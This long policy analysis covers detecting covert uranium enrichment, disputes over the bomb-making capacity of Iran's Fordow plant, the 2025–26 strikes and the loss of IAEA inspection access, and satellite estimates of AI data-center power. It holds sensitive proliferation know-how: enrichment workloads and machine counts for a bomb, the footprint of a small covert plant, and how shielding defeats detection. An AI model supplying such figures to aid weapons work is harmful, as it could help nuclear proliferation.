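An enrichment plant for weapons can be much smaller than even Fordow. Habib's example is a plant that makes 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, enough for a simple implosion bomb. This takes about 190 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram, or 4,750 SWU a year. A P-2 centrifuge does about 5 SWU a year, so the plant needs roughly 1,000 of them. At 200 watts each, they draw 200 kilowatts, and at the density of existing plants they fill about 500 square meters, slightly more than a basketball court.

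If the operator starts with reactor fuel enriched to 4.4 percent, the work falls to about 1,500 SWU and the plant needs only 300 machines. By the same ratios, it would draw 60 kilowatts and occupy 150 square meters. A satellite can photograph a building of that size, but neither its roof nor its power supply would distinguish it from an ordinary workshop.

A centrifuge plant releases very little uranium, so it is hard to detect by air sampling, an obvious alternative. Habib adds that sampling costs rise steeply with the area covered. Most proposals therefore cover only selected areas within a region, and a plant elsewhere in the region could go undetected.

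Habib's own idea was to detect the centrifuge motors by their magnetic field. The motors run on alternating current at a much higher frequency than the public grid, about 4,000 cycles per second in his model, and the current produces a magnetic field at the same frequency. He calculated how far away a sensor could distinguish this field from natural background noise, most of which comes from lightning. The ranges below are for 1,000 centrifuges, and the lower figure in each is for a place with more background noise.

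| Motor casing | Detection distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1–2.1 km |
| Aluminum, 10 mm thick | 70–150 m |
| Aluminum, 50 mm thick | less than 10 m |

Building a bigger plant adds little to the distance at which a sensor can detect it. The motors do not run in step, so their fields partly cancel out, and ten times as many machines produce a field only about three times as strong. Because the field weakens with the cube of the distance, a sensor can detect that stronger field from only about one and a half times as far away.

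Depth matters somewhat more at Fordow than at Natanz. Every 36 meters of wet soil reduces the motors' field to 37 percent of its strength. If the mountain conducted electricity as well as wet soil, its 80 to 90 meters of rock would remove about nine-tenths of the signal and roughly halve the detection distance. Dry rock would block less. But if the motors were shielded, the sensor would still have to be so close that it would probably be inside the military base.

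Habib also tested whether power lines could reveal a centrifuge plant, which uses frequency converters to drive its motors. He ran a small motor from one converter and measured the supply line about 60 centimeters away. Electrical noise rose across a broad band, but there was no peak at the motor's own frequency to identify it.

### Was Fordow the right size for a bomb program?

The American case against Fordow relied heavily on the plant's size. The administration's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, said 3,000 centrifuges were too few to refuel power reactors regularly but might suit a military purpose. At the press briefing, an official said the plant could make enough weapon-grade uranium for "a bomb or two a year."

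Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, agreed that Fordow was too small to fuel a large reactor but disagreed that it was well suited to making bombs. In Nuclear Engineering International, they assumed that each centrifuge would produce 0.44 SWU per year, the rate they had calculated for the same type at Natanz. At that rate, Fordow would take close to a century to produce one year's fuel for a large reactor. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb would take more than 3.4 years from natural uranium, or about a year from reactor-grade material.

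They thought either route would probably fail. To start from natural uranium, Iran would have to divert uranium gas from an inspected plant or secretly build another plant to make it. To start from reactor-grade uranium, it would have to take some from Natanz, and the IAEA would almost certainly notice before Fordow had enriched enough for a single bomb. They also doubted Iran's claim that such a small plant could replace Natanz after an attack. They thought Fordow made sense only with better centrifuges or as one of several such plants.

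David Albright and Paul Brannan thought these times were far too long. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009), they used Natanz's recent output to estimate 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine. They considered even this too low, because the IAEA's count of working machines included some that were broken or idle. Between June and October 2009, the count fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, yet daily output stayed the same. Albright and Brannan expected new machines at Fordow to reach 1.0 to 1.5 SWU each, enough for a bomb in roughly a year from natural uranium.

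A few days later, Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, tested the lower figure against Natanz's actual output. At 0.44 SWU each, 3,936 machines should have produced at most 704 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas a year, but Natanz was producing about 996 kilograms, which implies 0.62 SWU per machine. If 4,920 machines produced that much, the figure would be about 0.50, so a good part of the disagreement was about how many machines to count. The check persuades me that 0.44 was too low, but it doesn't establish that Fordow would have reached 1.0 or more.

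The time needed to enrich uranium for a bomb also depends on how much the bomb uses. Albright and Brannan assumed 15 to 25 kilograms, depending on the design. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, objected that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly require a test. The extra development time could offset the time saved on enrichment.

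Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) estimated that the plant would need two years per bomb at the centrifuges' performance at the time, which fell between the two sides' estimates. The archive later revealed Iran's own planning figure.

| Estimate | SWU per machine per year | From natural uranium | From low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | one bomb in over 3.4 years | one bomb in about a year |
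| Iran Watch | rate at the time | one bomb in two years | not given |
| Albright and Brannan, low case | 0.6–0.7 | 12–14 kg a year | faster |
| Albright and Brannan, expected case | 1.0–1.5 | 20–30 kg a year | faster |
| Iran's plan, from Albright and colleagues | not given | up to about 10 kg a year | about 30 kg a year |

Under a draft agreement in the archive, which Israeli officials dated to about 2001, the atomic energy organization would supply uranium enriched to 3 percent, and the Defense Ministry would take over the job of enriching it to over 90 percent. Fordow therefore did not have to do the first and largest part of the enrichment work. The plan was for it to produce about 30 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

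Albright and colleagues now calculated that Fordow would have made less than 10 kilograms a year from natural uranium if it had performed as Natanz did. This is below even the low estimate Albright had defended ten years earlier. Barzashka and Oelrich were right that Fordow was too small to supply a bomb program from natural uranium by itself. But its size made sense for the last stage of a larger program, which is apparently what Iran had designed it for.

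Iran would still have needed low-enriched uranium, and after 2003 its only domestic source was under inspection. It might have secretly bought some abroad, or openly seized the stock at Natanz and rushed to build a bomb. Barzashka and Oelrich objected that a seizure would certainly be detected. Albright and Brannan replied that Iran would expect detection, and that a secret plant would be most valuable then because an attacker would not know where the uranium had gone. Even if the attacker did know, 80 meters of rock would help protect the plant.

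It is harder to say whether Fordow was still a weapons plant when the world learned of it. Albright and colleagues report that in October 2009 inspectors found one hall with piping suited to low-enriched uranium, while workers in the other were tearing out the piping and cutting away rock to fit larger feed equipment. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall meant for weapon-grade uranium, which would have needed only small feed containers. But a cascade drawing reportedly from 2007 shows a plan for low-enriched uranium. Albright and his coauthors think Iran may have prepared the drawing as a cover story, but they acknowledge that not everyone accepts the inspectors' view.

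Iran did not help its case by later changing Fordow's declared purpose three times. It first described the plant as a 16-cascade backup for Natanz, then as half production plant and half research center, then as a plant for enriching uranium to 20 percent, and then as one for enriching to both 20 percent and 3.5 percent.

### What secrecy achieved

Iran kept Fordow secret from the public for about seven years, counting from the first construction in 2002, compared with one or two years for Natanz. Foreign intelligence agencies knew the site existed for most of that time, but they did not learn what it contained until early 2009, about two years before Iran planned to start the plant.

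In October 2009 Fordow contained no centrifuges, and Iran said that no uranium had ever entered it, so the heat and electrical noise of a working plant could not have exposed it. Satellite pictures of the construction contributed much to its discovery, along with what was probably a human source and a strong prior suspicion that Iran would build such a plant. If Iran had finished the plant unnoticed, little would have given it away afterwards, because a working centrifuge plant's signatures are faint.

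Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in December 2011, under inspection, and by early 2014 it had installed about 2,700 centrifuges there, of which only 696 were enriching. American and allied negotiators tried to have the plant closed and failed. The 2015 nuclear agreement banned enrichment there for 15 years but let 1,044 centrifuges stay. In early 2023, after that agreement had broken down, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had changed the plant's setup without telling them, and detected uranium enriched to 83.7 percent. By then Fordow had been public knowledge for more than 13 years, but the depth of its halls still made it hard to destroy.

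## The bombing of 2025 and the deeper Iranian sites since

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22, two days before the fighting stopped. Both countries already knew where Natanz and Fordow were, but the machines there were hard to reach under earth and rock. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing started.

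At Natanz, Israeli aircraft destroyed the pilot plant above ground and the electrical equipment that supplied the buried halls. American B-2 bombers later dropped two GBU-57 bombs on the halls. The GBU-57 weighs about 13,600 kilograms and burrows into the ground before it explodes. It is usually estimated to reach about 60 meters down, although this depends heavily on the material. The halls at Natanz are only 8 meters deep.

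Fordow's halls, 80 to 90 meters underground, are probably too deep for a GBU-57 to reach through solid rock. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, gives a total of 14 GBU-57s for the two plants. Two fell on Natanz, so 12 fell on Fordow. Fordow took six times as many bombs as Natanz, though it has at most 7 percent of the floor area of the Natanz halls.

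The third American target was Isfahan, where Iran turned uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. The strikes wrecked the plants above ground and damaged the entrances to a tunnel complex under a nearby mountain. Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told senators that the United States had not used its largest bombs there because the tunnels were too deep.

### How bombs damage centrifuges underground

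A direct hit is the simplest way to destroy a centrifuge hall, and one probably happened at Natanz. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso laid a picture of the bomb damage over an older one of the halls under construction and found that the hole was directly above a hall that held centrifuges. In September 2025, the IAEA also reported signs of direct impacts on the underground halls.

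The Natanz centrifuges may have been damaged by then, because Israel had cut their power. A centrifuge rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds, and many designs, including Iran's basic model, run faster than at least one of these. In a normal shutdown, operators remove the gas and slow the rotor through those speeds under control. If the main supply and the back-up generators fail together, the rotors slow down on their own and some may break. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned of such damage within days of the first Israeli strikes, before anything had hit the buried halls. The later bombing makes it impossible to tell from outside how many machines the power failure had broken.

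Shock can also break centrifuges that a bomb doesn't reach. A rotor spins at hundreds of meters per second very close to its casing, so a jolt that would barely affect a pump can make the two touch. The day after the American raid, Grossi said he expected very significant damage at Fordow, given the size of the explosions and the sensitivity of centrifuges to vibration. Centrifuges that weren't spinning would have had a better chance of surviving. Iran had nine days between the first Israeli strikes and the American raid to stop them, but inspectors have not been able to check whether it did.

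At Fordow the United States also sent bombs down the ventilation shafts. Caine said that six bombs went to each of two shafts. The first bomb at each was meant to break the concrete cap, the next four to fall through the opening and explode inside, and the last was a spare. He said the blast caused much of the damage as it traveled through the open tunnels. Albright and colleagues found bomb holes where the two shafts had been, which agrees with Caine's account of where the bombs were aimed but can't confirm what happened underground.

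Depth therefore gave Fordow only partial protection. The rock probably ruled out the kind of hit that Natanz took, but the plant still needed air, and the bombs could enter through its ventilation. Natanz had a similar weakness in its power supply, which deeper halls would not have removed. The uranium is much harder to damage than the centrifuges because it sits in heavy containers that don't need electricity or precise alignment, so deep tunnels protect a stockpile better than a working plant.

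### What outsiders know about the damage

Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (September 2025) reported an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. No inspector had entered the halls to count broken machines, so the figure is best understood as the number thought to have been in the bombed plants, assuming few survived.

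The evidence that the plants stopped working is better. By November 2025, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran had not repaired the electrical equipment at Natanz. It had scattered at least 19 chillers from the cooling system around the complex, probably so that one attack could not destroy them all. An operating plant would have needed those chillers. At Fordow, crews had built roads to the bomb holes and briefly put up a crane, apparently to assess the damage, then filled the holes with soil. The tunnel entrances were also full of soil, and probably nobody had entered through them.

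Both plants had also lost much of the industry that supported them. The strikes destroyed a centrifuge factory at Karaj and the Isfahan plant that made uranium gas. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could not at that point enrich uranium in any significant manner or make centrifuges in significant numbers.

### A second war

On February 27, 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported that commercial satellite pictures showed activity at Natanz and Fordow. Without access, the agency could not tell what the activity was for. A picture of Natanz from late January shows a new roof over a building that the 2025 strikes had destroyed, hiding any work underneath.

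The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, beginning a war in which strikes also hit data centers in the Gulf. On March 2 the IAEA (2026) said it had no indication of hits on nuclear facilities. On March 3 new satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. Iran reported further attacks on Natanz that month. The IAEA also saw severe damage to a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors use.

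The war had not formally ended by late November. Cook describes months of relative quiet, little progress toward a peace deal, and repeated hints from President Trump that large strikes might resume. In October, Vice President Vance told Reuters that Iran would have to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity, but it was unclear what he meant.

As of December 2026, Iran is probably not enriching uranium on a large scale, because the three plants it was known to be operating before June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged. The IAEA cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped, since it has not been inside any of Iran's four declared enrichment plants since the bombing began. In February 2021 it also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so nobody outside Iran has a reliable count of the centrifuges that Iran built but never installed.

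### The uranium enriched to 60 percent

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, so the main uncertainty is where it is now. By an IAEA measure, the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Enriching the 60 percent stock to 90 percent would take very little further work. According to the formula for separative work, making 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium would take about 44 kilograms of the stock and 56 SWU if the operator leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in the depleted stream. Starting from natural uranium would take about 4,750 SWU. The table shows what one cascade of 174 machines, the size Iran used at Fordow, could do with the 60 percent material. The power and floor space estimates use the same rough per-machine figures as those for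 Natanz and Fordow.

| | Older machine, 1 SWU a year | Better machine, 5 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce 25 kg | about 4 months | just over 3 weeks |
| Power | 17–52 kW | 17–52 kW |
| Floor space | about 200 square meters | about 200 square meters |

These figures assume ideal conditions, whereas a real plant would take time to start up and would run below full efficiency. Iran would also have to turn the enriched gas into metal for a bomb, and the strikes destroyed the building at Isfahan where it could have done this. But bombing the large plants did not undo the enrichment already done, and a secret plant able to finish enriching the uranium could fit in a workshop.

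Iran may have moved some of its enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began in 2025, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect nuclear equipment and materials, and promised to explain them in due time. In November 2025 the IAEA still thought the uranium had not left Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow, although Iran could have moved it within those sites.

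Much of the 60 percent uranium is probably in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was there. Albright and colleagues had seen Iran clear one of the three entrances and put up thick barriers, apparently to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic there. This activity is consistent with Iran wanting to protect the stockpile and keep access to it, but pictures of the traffic don't show whether the vehicles carried uranium in, carried it out or only brought construction workers.

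The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month. By December 2026 it had gone almost 18 months without checking Iran's. In June, the IAEA (2026) said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of where the material was and what Iran had done with it. Returning inspectors could weigh whatever Iran showed them, but to establish that nothing was missing, they would also have to reconstruct what had happened to the material since their last check, partly from Iran's own account.

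### Three sites that inspectors have not seen

Outsiders are asking about three other Iranian sites, and a different part of the information is missing for each.

| Site | Existence | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe Mountain | Iran announced the project in 2020 | known | unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it in June 2025 | unknown to the IAEA, probably the Isfahan tunnels | unknown |
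| Behjatabad | visible to satellites since the winter of 2025–26 | known | unknown, possibly missiles |

#### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is just south of the Natanz plant. Cook puts its depth at up to 100 meters, under granite, which would make it slightly deeper than Fordow. It has two tunnel complexes. Iran dug the older one in 2007 and has never said why. It announced the newer one in 2020 as a factory for assembling advanced centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues put the planned output at several thousand a year.

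The dispute is about whether Iran has told the whole truth about that purpose. Albright and his coauthors think the newer halls are large enough for an enrichment plant as well. They also suspect that Iran moved enriched uranium from Natanz into the 2007 tunnels during the war, because it has since made the tunnel entrances harder to reach. Both suspicions are plausible, but the halls' size is weak evidence of what Iran intends to put there, and Iran would have strengthened the entrances after the bombing of its other sites whatever was behind them.

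The attackers did not visibly strike Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025, and building continued there. By November 2025, a wall around both complexes was complete. In July 2026, Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) described new satellite images that showed activity at Pickaxe Mountain and little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. Two months later, Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reported that Grossi had also seen signs of movement there, but that inspectors still did not know what was happening inside.

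Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place there and keeps the IAEA out. Trump said on November 26 that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" in the area, but that it would definitely hit the mountain if it attacked Iran again. He and Grossi spoke more than two months apart, and movement outside a tunnel does not necessarily mean nuclear work inside. The American military seems to take the depth seriously. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57.

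#### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but the bombing started that morning and they never went.

IAEA inspectors still do not know where to find the enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in its November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether there was nuclear material inside. Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, and Albright and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but one senior diplomat described its whereabouts as unknown. In February 2026, Iran said that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been "subjected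 to" military attack, but did not say whether the plant had contained uranium or could operate.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened at Fordow, where foreign agencies watched the tunnels for years before they knew what was going in. At Isfahan, outsiders knew Iran claimed to have an enrichment plant before they could match the claim to a particular hall. The plant might have been almost ready, or just an empty room with plans for one. If it is in the tunnels, it may be very near the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

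In February 2026 the IAEA offered to begin by reviewing the plant's design documents, either at the site or elsewhere, such as the atomic energy organization's headquarters in Tehran. Iran did not take up the offer. Physical danger cannot explain the refusal, because inspectors could have reviewed the documents in an office without entering a damaged tunnel. Iran may have feared more bombing, since an attacker could also use the drawings.

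#### Behjatabad

The newest of the three sites lies near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, credits a social media user with spotting it first. Daily commercial satellite pictures, in which each pixel covers about 3 meters, show new roads, piles of excavated rock, and a small area with earth banks that probably holds explosives for the digging. Crews started on the western side of the mountain but stopped after a few months. The rock there was red, while the rock from the tunnels they are still digging is gray and gold, so Lair thinks the western side may have been bad for tunneling.

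He estimates from elevation maps that the tunnels could be 150 meters deep, or over 200 meters if they turn toward the middle of the mountain. That is roughly twice the depth of Fordow. Such estimates depend on guesses about where the tunnels go underground.

Lair's best guess is that the Revolutionary Guards are building a missile base, because the location and tunnel entrances look like those of other bases in Iran. He would reconsider if Iran finished the site without adding garages or the buildings where crews check missiles. Cook reports that the Institute for Science and International Security says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out." The two positions are compatible, but Lair's is more useful because he names the evidence that would change his mind. Nothing published so far ties the site to uranium or centrifuges.

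The institute dates the first visible work to December 2025, and Lair dates it to January 2026. Either way, the public learned of the site within a year of the start of digging, sooner than at Natanz or Fordow, despite the war. Frequent commercial satellite images have probably made large excavations harder to hide, but one quick discovery cannot show how many smaller sites remain unnoticed.

### Why satellites could not replace inspectors

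Satellite pictures have shown that Iran is digging, where it is digging, and sometimes what kind of rock comes out, but they have shown little of what it puts in the tunnels. Before the bombing, inspectors could check this at declared plants. At Fordow in 2023, they found an altered centrifuge setup and uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, neither of which a satellite picture would have shown.

The IAEA had lost some of that access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the stricter rule on reporting new plants. It still had regular access to the declared plants in June 2025, but it stopped inspecting when the bombing began. By the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

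By late February 2026, inspectors had visited none of the facilities bombed in June 2025. They had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that were unharmed, all except a power plant in the early stages of construction. A September 2025 agreement on how to resume inspections lasted until November 20, when the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium and Iran declared the agreement void. Inspections stopped again after the second round of attacks, and by early June the IAEA had returned to only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

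Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argues that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Grossi had already rejected the underlying claim in February, when he told Iran that its obligations could not depend on the removal of what it saw as threats. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling."

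Grossi has the stronger legal case, since Iran's safeguards agreement has no exemption for bombed sites. But Najafi is right that the attacks changed Iran's behavior. Inspectors were entering Natanz and Fordow until June 2025, and when Iran later reopened some sites, the ones it kept closed were almost exactly those that had been bombed. Iran may also have welcomed an excuse to keep its uranium out of sight, which would have led to the same refusals.

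The attackers lost information too. Until the first strikes, every government got regular IAEA reports on the centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow and the enriched uranium they produced. When the United States was threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain in late 2026, no inspector could tell it whether the tunnels held centrifuges or uranium, or were still empty.

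## Open AI campuses: Colossus 2, Horinger and the Gulf data centers hit in 2026

The companies that build the largest AI data centers rarely hide them. They announce the sites, apply for permits and describe the chips to investors, while commercial satellites photograph the construction. In late 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, had public estimates for 96 AI data centers with a combined facility power of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. These sites show what a large training cluster looks like from outside when its owner makes little effort to disguise it.

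### Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more computing capacity than any other AI data center Epoch AI knows of. SpaceX's AI business, formerly the separate company xAI, shares it with the AI company Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming software. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it second by electrical capacity, behind a site Amazon owns in New Carlisle, Indiana.

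Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI normally estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For Colossus 2, that gives 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts, over a thousand times the estimate for Fordow. These figures are capacities, and Epoch AI expects the average data center on its list to use 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

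SpaceX put gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, instead of waiting for the public grid to supply all this power. It may have chosen Southaven because it could get approval faster there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 gigawatts of gas and battery capacity for Colossus 2. The turbines have drawn a lot of attention, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes local fights over permits and pollution. The company disclosed little about its batteries, but Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reports that a July satellite picture shows 720 of Tesla's large battery units at the Memphis hub.

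On November 29, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, was connecting Colossus 2 to its grid at 500 kilovolts for almost 1 gigawatt of extra power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that the utility had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live and repeated the gigawatt figure, which may have come from Musk.

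Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, in rows of air-cooled chillers and large arrays of fans. Two buildings are running, and a third had half its roof in June 2026. Epoch AI expects the third building to bring the site to about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in early 2027. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more data centers in late October.

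The best available figure for floor area is from a newsletter, Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, which gives 2.6 million square feet (about 240,000 square meters) for three buildings, including the older Colossus 1. That is roughly four to five times the area of the two Natanz halls. Including the 300 megawatts that Colossus 1 can draw, the Memphis buildings need about 6 kilowatts per square meter, compared with 80 to 250 watts for a full Natanz. A large AI site therefore differs from a centrifuge plant much more in heat than in floor area.

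The buildings also went up quickly. Crews began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 or so chips were running by October. For Colossus 1, xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory in 122 days. Natanz took about six years from the start of construction to the first large group of centrifuges underground. Analysts who rely on spotting construction would have much less time with a data center. If the operator reuses an old factory, there may be no new building to spot, though the chillers, turbines and substations outside would still be new.

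### Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has its flagship AI data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The project has been public from the start. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an official ceremony preceded the land clearing in October 2023, and the local government announced in 2026 that one building had passed a completion milestone.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the cooling equipment to tell them apart. One building in the northern zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the southern and western zones are crowded with towers and chillers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to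 hold powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average.

That left four buildings with enough cooling equipment to support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that less is actually running, because only about 76 percent of the server racks in the area are reportedly in use, which reduces the figure to about 216 megawatts. One of the four buildings was also still being fitted out in the fall, and the other three account for 170 megawatts.

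The analysts judged whether a building was operating by looking for parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers and colored "ghosts" on the fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a turning fan leaves a colored smear.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 1.11 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
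| Facility power, at 1.2–1.4 times IT power | 1.1–1.3 GW | 200–240 MW |
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Buildings in operation | two | three, with a fourth due in December 2026 |
| Cooling | air-cooled chillers and condensers, mostly beside the buildings | cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on the roofs |
| Power source | gas turbines and batteries, plus a new grid link | probably the public grid, with back-up generators |

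Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The 90 percent confidence range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is still one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Horinger uses 18 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2 to supply that 7 percent of the computing, which works out to about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing. American export controls have kept Huawei's chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. A government that had to rely on Huawei's present chips would have to remove correspondingly more heat for the same amount of computing.

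### From counting fans to estimating megawatts

Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from pictures because the equipment that removes the chips' heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure, which begins with finding the site.

Epoch AI usually gets a data center's rough location from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media posts, and then searches satellite pictures for it. For instance, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. It looked through free satellite pictures of the county for newly cleared land, found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon data center it already knew in Indiana. Occasionally it finds a site by accident, as when it was looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

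The analysts check that a large building is a data center and not a warehouse by looking for a combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then buy sharper pictures to identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each one, which requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or finer.

A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the number and size of the fans into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

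IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak overhead for the whole site

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, and the peak overhead is the factor of 1.2 or 1.4.

Finally, the analysts check their estimate against permits and company documents. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute carries away about 4.4 kilowatts, so that flow carries away almost 212 megawatts.

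When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply it by the server power needed per chip and add 14 percent for other computing equipment. This is more reliable than counting fans, and it seems to be how Epoch AI got its headline figure for Colossus 2. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes groups of chips with about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts of server power. These add up to 830 megawatts, and adding 14 percent gives Epoch AI's 946. The cooling equipment in the pictures could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. These independent estimates are within about 10 percent of the published figure, but that figure depends on the company's own disclosure.

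Horinger better shows what outsiders could learn about an owner that discloses less. Analysts had to estimate the power from the cooling equipment, then guess the chips from what Huawei was estimated to be selling about four months before each building opened. Their highest estimate is four times their lowest.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The specifications of cooling equipment allow larger errors, because the same unit can remove from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. But in two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost perfect, and where it had some other figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

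The model may be less accurate than that record suggests, because Epoch AI adjusted it after seeing larger errors on the same reference data. The sites with good reference data are also ones whose owners or local governments publish documents.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting it. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious fans outside and gives the model no cooling signature to use, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

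Forecasting is even harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Epoch later estimated that the site was well short of that in April and passed it by mid-June. An error of a few months could matter a great deal to a government trying to decide whether a rival was about to start a large training run.

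On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier, its first 13 sites had covered about 15 percent. Much of the rest may be missing simply because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also says that some sites are too obscure to appear in any source it searches, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity.

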